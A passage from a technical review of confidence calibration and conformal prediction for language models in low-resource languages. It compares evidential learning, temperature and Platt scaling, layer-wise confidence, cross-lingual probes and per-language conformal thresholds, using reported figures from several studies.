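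Shen and colleagues build on two papers by Bengs and colleagues. By Shen and colleagues' account, the first (2022) showed that the uncertainty learned by such methods does not vanish even with infinite data. The second (2023) argued that there may be no proper scoring rule for distributions over probabilities. In that case, no loss computed from ordinary labels would reliably make the correct S the best output. Juergens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also found problems of identifiability, meaning that the training data do not determine which output is correct. They describe the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A vacuity of 0.2 would then not correspond to a particular amount of ignorance, though comparing the vacuity of two inputs to the same model could still be informative.

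Wang gives a short proof for language models. Suppose a context x, such as the last eight characters of a text, occurs n(x) times in training. The total loss is then

total loss = Σ_x n(x) × (average loss in context x)

The number of times a context x occurs in training, n(x), only multiplies the average loss for that context, so it doesn't change which output minimizes that loss. If one context occurs twice and another 2,000 times, and both are always followed by "e", the best output is the same for both. This holds for ordinary training and for the usual evidential losses.

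The proof assumes that the model's output for each context can vary independently. Real networks share parameters between contexts and update less often on rare ones, so S could still depend somewhat on a context's frequency. But Wang's experiments suggest that the penalty affects S far more. In a model with 54 possible characters, the median S was 55 with the usual penalty and 22,061 without it.

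These arguments concern inputs that resemble the training data. For unfamiliar input, the loss sets no target for S, which depends instead on how the network extrapolates. Vacuity may therefore rise on such input, as it did on mathematics. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are best seen as detectors of out-of-distribution input. Chun and colleagues concede that the benefits of their method are "largely empirical rather than theoretical", but argue that consistent improvements are what matters for practical use. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a detector, but it doesn't justify reading vacuity as the amount a model has left to learn.

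### Training on actual counts

If the usual losses ignore how often a context occurred, an obvious remedy is to give the model the counts. Wang tried this with very small models that predict the next character of a novel. Some learned from about a million characters of *Moby-Dick* and others from about 700,000 characters of *Emma*. These texts are small enough to count every eight-character context exactly.

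Wang's model has a separate output for S, so it can combine a high probability with little evidence. Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.3 × (ln S − ln(S₀ + n(x)))²

where cross-entropy is the ordinary next-token loss and S₀ is a small constant. Wang withheld the counts of 20% of the contexts to see whether the model could estimate them. It still saw these contexts as ordinary text.

On the withheld contexts from *Moby-Dick*, the rank correlation between S and the true count was 0.173 after adjusting for the model's confidence, compared with −0.006 under standard evidential training. The new signal was better than none, but S was a poor estimate of the count itself, since giving every withheld context the same value would have produced a smaller typical error.

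The clearest success was detecting eight-character strings that never occurred in training. S separated them from familiar strings with an AUROC of 0.759 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.763 on *Emma*, while the entropy of the next-character prediction was at chance (0.493 and 0.487). Entropy misses unseen strings because they can be as easy to continue as familiar ones. Looking up each string in an index of the training text would detect every unseen one, but the trained model doesn't require an index.

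This ability did not help with deferral. Wang averaged the selective error over all answer rates, so lower is better. Ranking predictions by entropy gave 0.306 on *Moby-Dick*, and ranking them by S gave 0.534. The model was wrong on 53.3% of all characters, so a random order would have done about as well as S. When Wang combined the two signals, the best combination gave S no weight. More than half of the errors (56%) came after strings that appeared in the training data, often because several next characters were possible.

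Wang also tested whether S responds to a change in exposure by adding eight more copies of 150 short passages to the training text and retraining the model. S should have more than doubled for contexts that had originally occurred once. Compared with similar contexts that Wang did not repeat, it rose by only about 1.6% where the model was given the new counts and 0.2% where the counts were withheld.

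Wang attributes this to the model learning what common strings look like without recording how often it saw each one. A test with random strings, which have no typical spelling to learn, supports this explanation. The model learned the counts it was given, but S was no better than chance at detecting new random strings.

A second version replaced the count with a measure of how well the predicted character agrees with statistics from the training text. Combining this signal with entropy lowered the average selective error on *Moby-Dick* from 0.297 to 0.295. Using the statistics directly gave 0.240, so the model had learned only part of what they contain.

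All these results come from two-layer models, each trained on a single novel. A large language model might track its exposure more accurately, but nobody has shown this, and counting contexts across trillions of tokens is much harder than counting them in one book.

### No tests on low-resource languages

None of these studies tested evidential learning on a low-resource language. The language-model experiments all used English text, and Shen and colleagues used images. It is therefore unknown whether a model fine-tuned on English questions would show higher vacuity on questions in Wolof, or whether familiar Latin letters and French loanwords would keep it low.

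AfriMMLU would suit such a test because its questions have four options in every language, which avoids the mismatch McNamara found. To help with deferral, vacuity would have to rank right answers above wrong ones within Wolof better than the top probability the model already provides.

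## Can confidence be corrected with few or no labels in the target language?

Evidential learning requires retraining the model. Recalibration takes much less computation because it only adjusts the confidence of a finished model, but it needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in languages such as Wolof and Ewe. Researchers have therefore tried fitting the adjustment on English, training on translated questions, and reading confidence from parts of the network that seem to work similarly in many languages.

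### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the score of every option by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p(option j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the temperature that maximizes the probability of the correct answers to a set of labelled questions.

Platt scaling instead adjusts the final confidence with the curve given earlier, which has two adjustable numbers, a slope s and an offset t.

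Suppose a question's four options have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.71. A temperature of 2 lowers this confidence to 0.48, and a temperature of 4 lowers it to 0.35. Platt scaling with s = 0.5 and t = −1.5 lowers it to 0.26.

With four answer options, temperature scaling can't bring the confidence below 0.25, the point at which all four probabilities are equal. When the confidence is a single number, such as stated confidence, the only two outcomes are right and wrong, so temperature scaling can't lower it past 0.5. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the stated confidence of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.464 on a task about the emotional intensity of texts. With 1,000 labels, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.020 and temperature scaling only to 0.398. After temperature scaling the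 Brier score was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 for reporting 50% every time, so the confidence was probably still near 0.5. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice where a model is right only a third of the time, as on the African exam questions.

Neither method changes the model's answers, and Platt scaling also preserves their ranking by confidence. Temperature scaling can change that ranking when questions have more than two options. Suppose one question's options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, while another's top option has 0.48 and the other three share the rest evenly. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the first confidence at 0.50 and raises the second to 0.72. The effect seems tiny in practice. When Zhou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions in 15 languages, the model's AUROC did not change.

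### Labels borrowed from English

In *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022) tested whether English labels are enough to correct confidence in other languages. They trained mBERT and XLM-R on six tasks in English, fitted four recalibration methods on English examples only, and applied the models to seven other languages. Calibration was worse in these languages, especially those distant from English, but temperature scaling still helped, even in distant languages such as Arabic. It helped less when the task was to find names of several words, where the confidence combines predictions for each word.

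Yang and colleagues compared English labels with labels in several languages. The results for mBERT on questions about given passages, with ECE averaged over 12 languages, were:

| Remedy | Labelled examples | ECE, all languages | ECE, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| Temperature fitted on English | 10,600 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Temperature fitted on seven languages | 3,000 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
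| Fine-tuning with five more languages | 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.053 |

They conclude that a small multilingual set works better than a larger English one. The difference in these results is slight, since English labels alone gave 0.101 of the 0.105 improvement. The multilingual set also made calibration in English a little worse.

A single temperature, whether fitted on English or on many languages at once, can only work if the model makes a similar error in every language. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one on all 15 languages, the ECE of Aya Expanse, which is overconfident in all of them, fell from 0.244 to 0.154. But the ECE of Llama, which is well calibrated in English and underconfident in German and Japanese, rose from 0.224 to 0.234.

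Machine translation offers another way to reuse English labels, because the answer to a question stays the same in translation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and mT5 on different mixes of English and translated examples:

| Fine-tuning data | mBERT, ECE | mT5, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 9,929 English examples | 0.178 | 0.241 |
| The same, plus translations into five languages | 0.056 | 0.224 |
| 59,574 English examples | 0.122 | 0.233 |
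| 59,574 examples, split between six languages | 0.056 | 0.210 |

The journal version of *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that cheap translations effectively improve calibration. This is true of mBERT, whose ECE fell by 69%, but mT5's fell by only 13%. The five languages were Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese, which all have good translation systems.

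Fitting a temperature on translated questions would take even less work, but these experiments used translations only for fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that models were more overconfident on Tamil reading questions translated by humans than on those translated by a language model, so a temperature fitted on machine-translated questions could leave some overconfidence on human-translated ones.

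*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method for correcting an instruction-tuned model's confidence without labels, using the confidence of the same model before tuning as a reference. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, this lowered ECE from 0.218 to 0.039. The method might suit low-resource languages, because Huang and colleagues found that base models were usually better calibrated than their tuned versions across 42 languages. But the base model would have to be well calibrated in the target language, and checking that takes labels.

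### A small labelled set in the target language

Correcting the overall level of confidence takes few labels. If a model is right 35% of the time, 25 labelled questions are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 19 percentage points, 100 to within 9, and 250 to within 6 (95% intervals). Grimbly fitted each Platt curve for the African languages on only 250 labelled questions, and the curves removed most of the calibration error. In the earlier work on mBERT and XLM-R, Ahuja and colleagues used up to 2,500 target-language examples for temperature scaling or further fine-tuning.

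With fewer labels than that, a developer might combine them with a large set from elsewhere. *BUDDY*, a method published in 2026, does this in three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of calibrators on the large source set.
2. Fit a separate temperature for each group of examples, to correct errors that affect a whole group.
3. Adapt the result to the target, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target examples.

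The weights in the third step come from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that an example belongs to the target set rather than the source set. A common rule is to divide the target probability by the source probability. An example with a 20% chance of being from the target set would then get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and one with an 80% chance would get a weight of 4. *BUDDY* improved calibration over other methods on multiple-choice and open-ended questions with few target samples.

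The method assumes that both sets contain the same task and that they overlap, but sets in different languages may not overlap at all in the features the discriminator uses. If the source set is in English and the target set in Wolof, a discriminator that uses the text will classify nearly every example correctly. All the English examples then get weights close to zero, and only the small Wolof set remains. A discriminator that used subject or difficulty instead of wording might avoid this, but *BUDDY*'s published summary describes no test across languages.

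Labels can also be used to train a new model. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) measured how many labels a simple classifier needs to match Jev, the commercial decision model mentioned earlier, at judging whether sentences in ten regional languages of Indonesia are positive, neutral or negative. Jev had seen no examples of the task. The classifier still fell short of Jev with 500 labels in nine of the languages, but 25 were enough in Buginese, where Jev did badly.

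The standard was strict because the classifier's lower confidence bound had to reach Jev's score. In Acehnese, Toba Batak and Madurese, the classifier's average score with 500 labels was already higher than Jev's. These label budgets concern accuracy, and Fadli and colleagues leave the number of labels needed to correct a confidence threshold to future work.

Recalibration might not have helped Jev much. Its ECE was lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian on two sentiment datasets, by 0.036 and 0.020, and not significantly different on a third dataset about emotions. Its selective error, averaged over all answer rates, was 0.039 to 0.090 higher in the regional languages. Fadli and colleagues interpret this as Jev's confidence being worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but the average also rises when a model makes more mistakes, and Jev made more in the regional languages.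 AUROC would have been a better test of ranking. Showing Jev the Indonesian original of a sentence raised accuracy by up to 37 percentage points, whereas machine translation into Indonesian often lowered it.

The labels were most useful for training a second model to combine with Jev. On the emotion task, Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of Jev's decisions with the lowest confidence to IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model they had fine-tuned on 3,000 labelled sentences per language. The combination had a macro-F1 (an average over the five emotions) of 0.676, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone. The two models made different mistakes, so IndoBERT supplied information that adjusting Jev's confidence could not have.

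### Confidence from the middle of the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. Ordinarily only the last layer's representation is turned into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to every layer and recorded the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer:

confidence at layer ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ), read at the final answer

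where h_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ and W is the output matrix. The answer stays the same, and only the source of the confidence changes.

In English, Llama's calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from layer 24 of 32 onwards, and then got worse by the last layer. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered ECE by more than 0.13 in German and 0.16 in Hindi, and raised it slightly in English.

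Zhou and colleagues suggest that later middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while the last layers specialise in producing text and have adapted mainly to English. This explanation fits the results and earlier research on such layers, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not test it by changing the training.

They built three methods on this finding. One uses the single layer with the lowest average ECE, another averages all "good" layers, meaning those better calibrated than the last, and the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE) chooses the good layers separately for each language. Some versions add isotonic regression, a form of recalibration that fits a rising step function to the labels. On new exam questions in 15 languages, the averages were:

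| Method | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, one isotonic curve for all languages | 0.202 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.681 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| Average of good layers | 0.118 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.686 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE with an isotonic curve per language | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

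The choice of layers explains only part of the low ECE in the bottom row, because LACE also used a separate curve for each language, while the last layer used one curve for all of them. The table doesn't include the last layer with a curve per language, which Grimbly's results suggest would already do well.

LACE raised AUROC from 0.652 to 0.794 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which recalibrating the last layer could not have done. It barely raised Aya's AUROC. Part of Llama's improvement may come from its trouble with the answer format, which seemed to lower its measured confidence in some languages. But Zhou and colleagues also found that middle layers were better calibrated under two other ways of scoring the options, so the format can't explain the whole pattern. Isotonic regression lowered AUROC again because each step of the curve gives many answers the same confidence.

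Some of the most striking results from individual layers call for caution. On school mathematics in Bengali, which Llama solved 18% of the time, one confidence signal had an ECE of 0.660 at the last layer and 0.016 at layer 23. But the researchers chose that layer using the same problems they scored it on, and a layer that gave every answer about 18% confidence would score just as well. When they chose layers on separate problems, LACE cut the average ECE outside English from 0.384 to 0.193 but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.181. On open-ended trivia, ECE fell less, from 0.257 to 0.211.

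LACE used 1,000 labelled questions per language. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers (an overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese shared many good layers in the larger Llama, so layers chosen for one language might also work for a related language that has no labels.

### A probe trained in French

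If a model's middle layers represent confidence the same way in every language, a probe trained in one language should work in others. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained probes on answers in French and tested them in Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese, without using any labels in those languages. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, had to write short answers instead of choosing between options.

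The probe first mixes the representations h_ℓ from all layers, then turns the mixture into a confidence:

α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σ_k exp(w_k)

h_mix = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h_mix + b)))

The weights α_ℓ add up to 1 and determine how much each layer counts. The product v · h_mix is the sum of the numbers in the mixture, each multiplied by a learned weight. Training adjusts w, v and b so that correct French answers get high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. The training data were roughly 3,000 to 3,700 French answers per model and dataset, which GPT-4.1 had marked as right or wrong.

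On MKQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe that read the last token of the answer gave these results. The "own" columns show the AUROC of a probe trained in the test language itself:

| Test language | Qwen3, AUROC | Qwen3, own | Qwen3, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Llama, own | Llama, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
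| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Much of the ability to rank answers carried over between languages. Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes in each of the other languages, and across all pairs, discrimination generally fell with linguistic distance. Probes did best in languages of the same family branch and script, such as French and Spanish. Some individual results, such as those for Russian, fit this pattern less well. Transfer to Japanese also depended on the model. The French probe did badly with Qwen3 and well with Llama, while an English probe did well with Qwen3 (AUROC 0.78) and badly with Llama (0.64). The Japanese figures are less certain because a check by native speakers found that GPT-4.1 had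 failed to recognise about 38% of the correct Japanese answers.

Calibration changed much less regularly. Kyriakou and colleagues find that it depends more on whether the model is about equally accurate in the two languages. That makes sense, because a probe trained where 27% of answers are right will predict a similar share elsewhere. But a difference in accuracy doesn't explain Llama's ECE of 0.54 in Spanish, where its accuracy was 24%, close to the 27% in French.

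Another possible cause is a constant difference between the representations of the two languages. Such a difference adds the same amount to v · h_mix for every answer, which raises or lowers all the confidences without changing their order. If this is the cause, the offset t in Platt scaling could correct it with a few Spanish labels.

The probe's main advantage over simpler signals is its calibration. Across two models, two datasets and five unseen languages, it had a lower ECE than the geometric mean of the token probabilities in 18 of 20 comparisons. However, the token probabilities ranked answers better in 12 of the 20, and they required no training. The ECE comparison is also unfair to the token probabilities, which were left uncorrected while the probe was trained on thousands of French labels. Correcting them with a Platt curve fitted on the same labels would have made the comparison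 fairer.

Removing middle layers from the mixture harmed the probe, while removing late ones sometimes helped in new languages, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as one with learned weights, so developers may not need to find the right layers. The choice of token mattered more. Reading the last token of the question, before the model had answered, usually gave better calibration in unseen languages but worse ranking.

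None of the six languages is low-resource. Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are less closely related to the training language or have less text, so its performance in Wolof could be well below the figures above.

### Reasoning in English

The most direct evidence on low-resource languages comes from *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, including low-resource ones. Prompting the models to reason at length in English before answering, while leaving the questions in the original language, substantially improved the uncertainty estimates in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource ones.

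Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models largely understand low-resource languages and that the unreliability arises when they generate text in them. Another explanation is that reasoning in English makes the answers more accurate. AUROC rose with accuracy in Grimbly's experiments, so better ranking may partly reflect better answers. Either improvement helps someone who wants to defer fewer questions.

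Models do not always understand the input, either. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a mathematics problem in Swahili for which the model's reasoning contained doubts about the wording and several possible interpretations. The final response gave a confident solution without mentioning those doubts. A confidence signal that takes the reasoning into account could use this information, which is unavailable to a user who sees only the final response.

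Alfarano and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best confidence signal in smaller models, while stated confidence was the best in larger ones. This may explain why stated confidence did so poorly in Grimbly's models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. It also fits the Indonesian study, where the stated confidence of large Claude and GPT models led to low selective error, although this was partly because the models were more accurate.

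### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they require and in whether they can change the order of answers, which is what matters for deferral:

| Remedy | Labels in the target language | Other requirements | Can it improve ranking within the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature or Platt curve fitted on English | None | Output probabilities, or any confidence signal for Platt | Practically no |
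| One Platt curve per language | About 250 | Any confidence signal | No |
| Fine-tuning on translated examples | None | Access to the weights and a good translation system | Possibly, but not measured |
| *BUDDY* | A small set | A large source set that overlaps with the target | Possibly, if groups differ within the language |
| LACE | 500 to 1,000 | Hidden states | Yes for Llama, hardly for Aya |
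| Probe trained in another language | None | Hidden states and thousands of labels in that language | Sometimes |
| Reasoning in English | None | Longer responses | Yes |

A team that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't see hidden states, so it is limited to Platt scaling and reasoning in English. In principle the two work well together, because reasoning can improve how confidence ranks the answers and a Platt curve can then correct the overall level of confidence. With an open model, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is a sensible signal to try first, since the French-trained probe often ranked answers no better.

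A correction fitted without labels in the target language still needs some labels to check whether it works. Without Spanish labels, nobody would have noticed that the French-trained probe had an ECE of 0.54 in Spanish with Llama. A hundred labelled questions would have been enough to reveal an error that large.

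## Does conformal prediction keep its guarantee on new languages?

Recalibration can make a model's confidence realistic, but it doesn't limit how often a system is wrong. Conformal prediction uses a similar number of labelled questions to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability the developer chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but it depends on one condition about the data that a new language can violate.

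### From labelled questions to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer chooses an error rate α, such as 0.10, and collects n labelled questions that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set. The method then works as follows:

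1. Give each calibration question a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score would be at most q, which means every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

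If q is 0.85, for example, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A question with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for A to D gets the set {A, B}.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ordering. The chance that it is among the k lowest is k/(n + 1), and the choice of k makes this at least 1 − α. The promise is therefore

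P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The condition, called *exchangeability*, is that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. If someone shuffled the questions together, you couldn't tell from their content which one was new. Exchangeability holds when all the questions are drawn at random from one pool, but it fails when the calibration questions are in English and the new one is in Wolof, because the language identifies the new question.

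Even when the condition holds, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, one with 90% of the people and one with 10%. If a method's sets always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, its coverage is exactly 90%. They add that, in general, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input.

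### How coverage varies with few labels

The promise is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For one particular calibration set, the true coverage can be higher or lower. If no scores are tied, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives its distribution as Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which has

mean = k / (n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

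With α = 0.10 and 20 labels, k is ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. Expected coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The guarantee controls only the mean, so the true coverage still has about a 7% chance of being below 80%. With 100 labels, that chance is about 0.2%.

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, measured the same quantities on African-language text by drawing calibration sets at random 30 times. Their results agree closely with the formula:

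| Labels | Rank used | Expected coverage | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th | 0.905 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 91st | 0.901 | 0.030 | about 0.03 |
| 200 | 181st | 0.900 | 0.021 | 0.02 |

Average measured coverage was 0.904 with 20 labels and between 0.897 and 0.903 with 50 or more.

For 90% coverage, conformal prediction stops being useful with fewer than nine labels. Eight labels give k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the possible answers. The guarantee still holds, because a set of all the possible answers always includes the right one.

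Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labels per language. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

### One threshold for many languages

A developer of a multilingual system could pool the labels from all its languages and compute a single threshold. Vangala and Vangala tested this on two datasets. MasakhaNEWS has news articles on seven topics in 16 languages used in Africa, including English. AfriSenti has positive, neutral and negative tweets in 12 languages, plus Oromo and Tigrinya, which have no training data.

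Their classifier is a logistic regression on weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, not a large language model. It trains in under four minutes on one processor core and correctly classified 87.6% of the news articles and 62.9% of the tweets.

If the conformal set contains exactly one label, the system issues that label. Otherwise it defers to a person. With α = 0.10, pooled coverage was 90.2% on the news and 90.1% on the tweets, as promised. But it varied widely between languages. The table shows some of the news results:

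| Language | Coverage, pooled threshold | Share deferred, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

On the tweets, coverage was more than two points below the target for seven of the 12 trained languages, but it was 93% for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A pooled threshold is fitted to the mixture of languages in the calibration set. Where the model tends to give the correct label a low probability, as in Somali, the threshold excludes too many correct labels.

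The remedy is to compute a separate threshold from each language's own labels, which restores exchangeability within the language. This brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every trained language, without retraining the model. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) had already found unequal coverage across language pairs and corrected it by calibrating each pair separately. A threshold that a company fixes in advance, as in the commercial interfaces studied in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), lacks even the pooled guarantee.

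Separate thresholds don't make the model more accurate, so the system avoids wrong labels by deferring more texts. Under the pooled threshold, it deferred only 9.5% of Somali articles, and 79.5% of the labels it issued were right. With a Somali threshold, it deferred 42.9%, and 94.4% were right. Wrong automatic labels fell from about 19% of all Somali articles to about 3%. For tweets, it deferred about 85% in Amharic and Xitsonga but only 35% in Igbo. The system tended to defer more often in languages where the model was less accurate, with a rank correlation between accuracy and deferral rate of −0.70 on the news and −0.97 on the tweets.

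Total deferrals rose from 6.6% to 10.1% on the news but fell slightly on the tweets, from 59.4% to 58.4%. With 20 calibration labels per language, the system deferred 17.5% of the news articles, compared with 10.9% when it used all the labels.

Vangala and Vangala argue that the gap between pooled and separate thresholds comes from the calibration step, not from their simple classifier. They are partly right, because any model whose confidence behaves differently in different languages will have such a gap. But its size depends on the model, so a large language model's could be smaller or larger.

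Using a separate threshold for each language also requires the system to identify the input's language. Language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages, and if the system gets the language wrong, it applies the wrong threshold.

Even calibration data in the right language can fail to be exchangeable with the test data. In most of their experiments, Vangala and Vangala mixed AfriSenti's official development and test data and split them at random. When they instead calibrated on the development data and evaluated on the test data, total coverage on the tweets fell to 87.9%. With separate thresholds, it was 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. The news results did not change. AfriSenti's development and test data evidently differ in some way, so a developer needs labels from the inputs that the system will receive.

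### Two languages the classifier had never seen

On Oromo and Tigrinya tweets, the pooled threshold gave coverage of 77.5% and 81.2%, but these figures include many sets with two or all three labels. The system issued a label for 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets. Only 33.8% and 37.6% of those labels were right, about the same as guessing among three classes.

The Oromo results also show that the guarantee is weaker than described. Vangala and Vangala state in their abstract that at most a fixed share of the labels the system assigns may be wrong, but their method limits wrong labels as a share of *all* inputs. Two thirds of the labels assigned in Oromo were wrong, but these made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, within the 10% limit. The guarantee therefore allows a very high selective error when the answer rate is low.

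Separate thresholds, estimated from a few hundred labels in each language, restored coverage to 90%. The system then deferred 96.8% of the Oromo tweets and 95.0% of the Tigrinya tweets. It labeled so few tweets that every label could be wrong without breaking the 10% limit. In practice, meeting the guarantee in a language the model can't read means sending nearly everything to a person. This is the right outcome, but it requires labels in that language.

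### Weighting calibration questions by similarity

Some researchers have tried to repair the guarantee without labels from the new source. In *weighted* conformal prediction, each calibration score counts in proportion to how typical its question is of the new source. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every score a weight of 1 and adds one imaginary infinite score, also with a weight of 1, to represent the new question. The weighted version gives that infinite score the weight w_new of the new question:

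q = the smallest score at which (total weight of scores up to q) / (w₁ + … + w_n + w_new) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds again if the weights are exactly right and the two sources differ only by the covariate shift described earlier, meaning that the relation between questions and answers is the same in both.

Exact weights are out of reach for text, which can vary in too many ways. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore estimate them from embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for prompts with similar meanings. Their method works as follows:

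1. Turn every calibration prompt and a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new source into embeddings.
2. Train a discriminator, as in *BUDDY*, and weight each calibration prompt by its odds of belonging to the new source, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups.
3. Give the infinite score the largest of the calibration weights instead of the new question's own weight.

The last step keeps the prediction set for an unusual question from including every answer, but it weakens the guarantee. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a term that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two sources, and nobody can measure that term without labels from the new source.

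Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on English MMLU exam questions with six options each. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. Weighted conformal prediction raised every model's median coverage and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Putting less weight on the infinite score could leave coverage too low, while putting more weight on it mainly enlarged the sets.

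These gains are useful, but all the questions were in English exam format. Applying the method across languages would also require an embedding model that places a question in Wolof near the same question in English.

### Adapting to an unknown mix of known groups

Another repair deals with a system that knows its groups but not how often each will occur. A helpline might have calibration labels in Swahili and Somali without knowing how many callers will use each. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that an input belongs to group k. (This is a different Wang from the author of the study on evidential learning.) The threshold is then the smallest q for which

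Σ_k λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where n_k is the number of calibration examples in group k and m_k(q) is how many of them score at most q. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being Swahili and a 20% chance of being Somali, a threshold that covers 92% of Swahili and 82% of Somali is enough, because 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.90.

The proof with the strictest assumption requires a perfect group classifier. A second proof requires only that the classifier be multicalibrated (the property described earlier for code) across all the mixtures that might occur. One variant averages the group probabilities over a batch of inputs and requires them to be right only on average. Another variant requires no group labels. It keeps the calibration examples most similar to each input and weights them by similarity. Wang and colleagues support this last variant with experiments but do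 not give a proof.

The test used photographs from 26 groups in 100 mixtures, with a coverage target of 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target in some mixtures, while both methods that use groups met it in all of them. The similarity method met it in most. Using the hardest group's threshold for every input also met the target, but its coverage was far higher than necessary.

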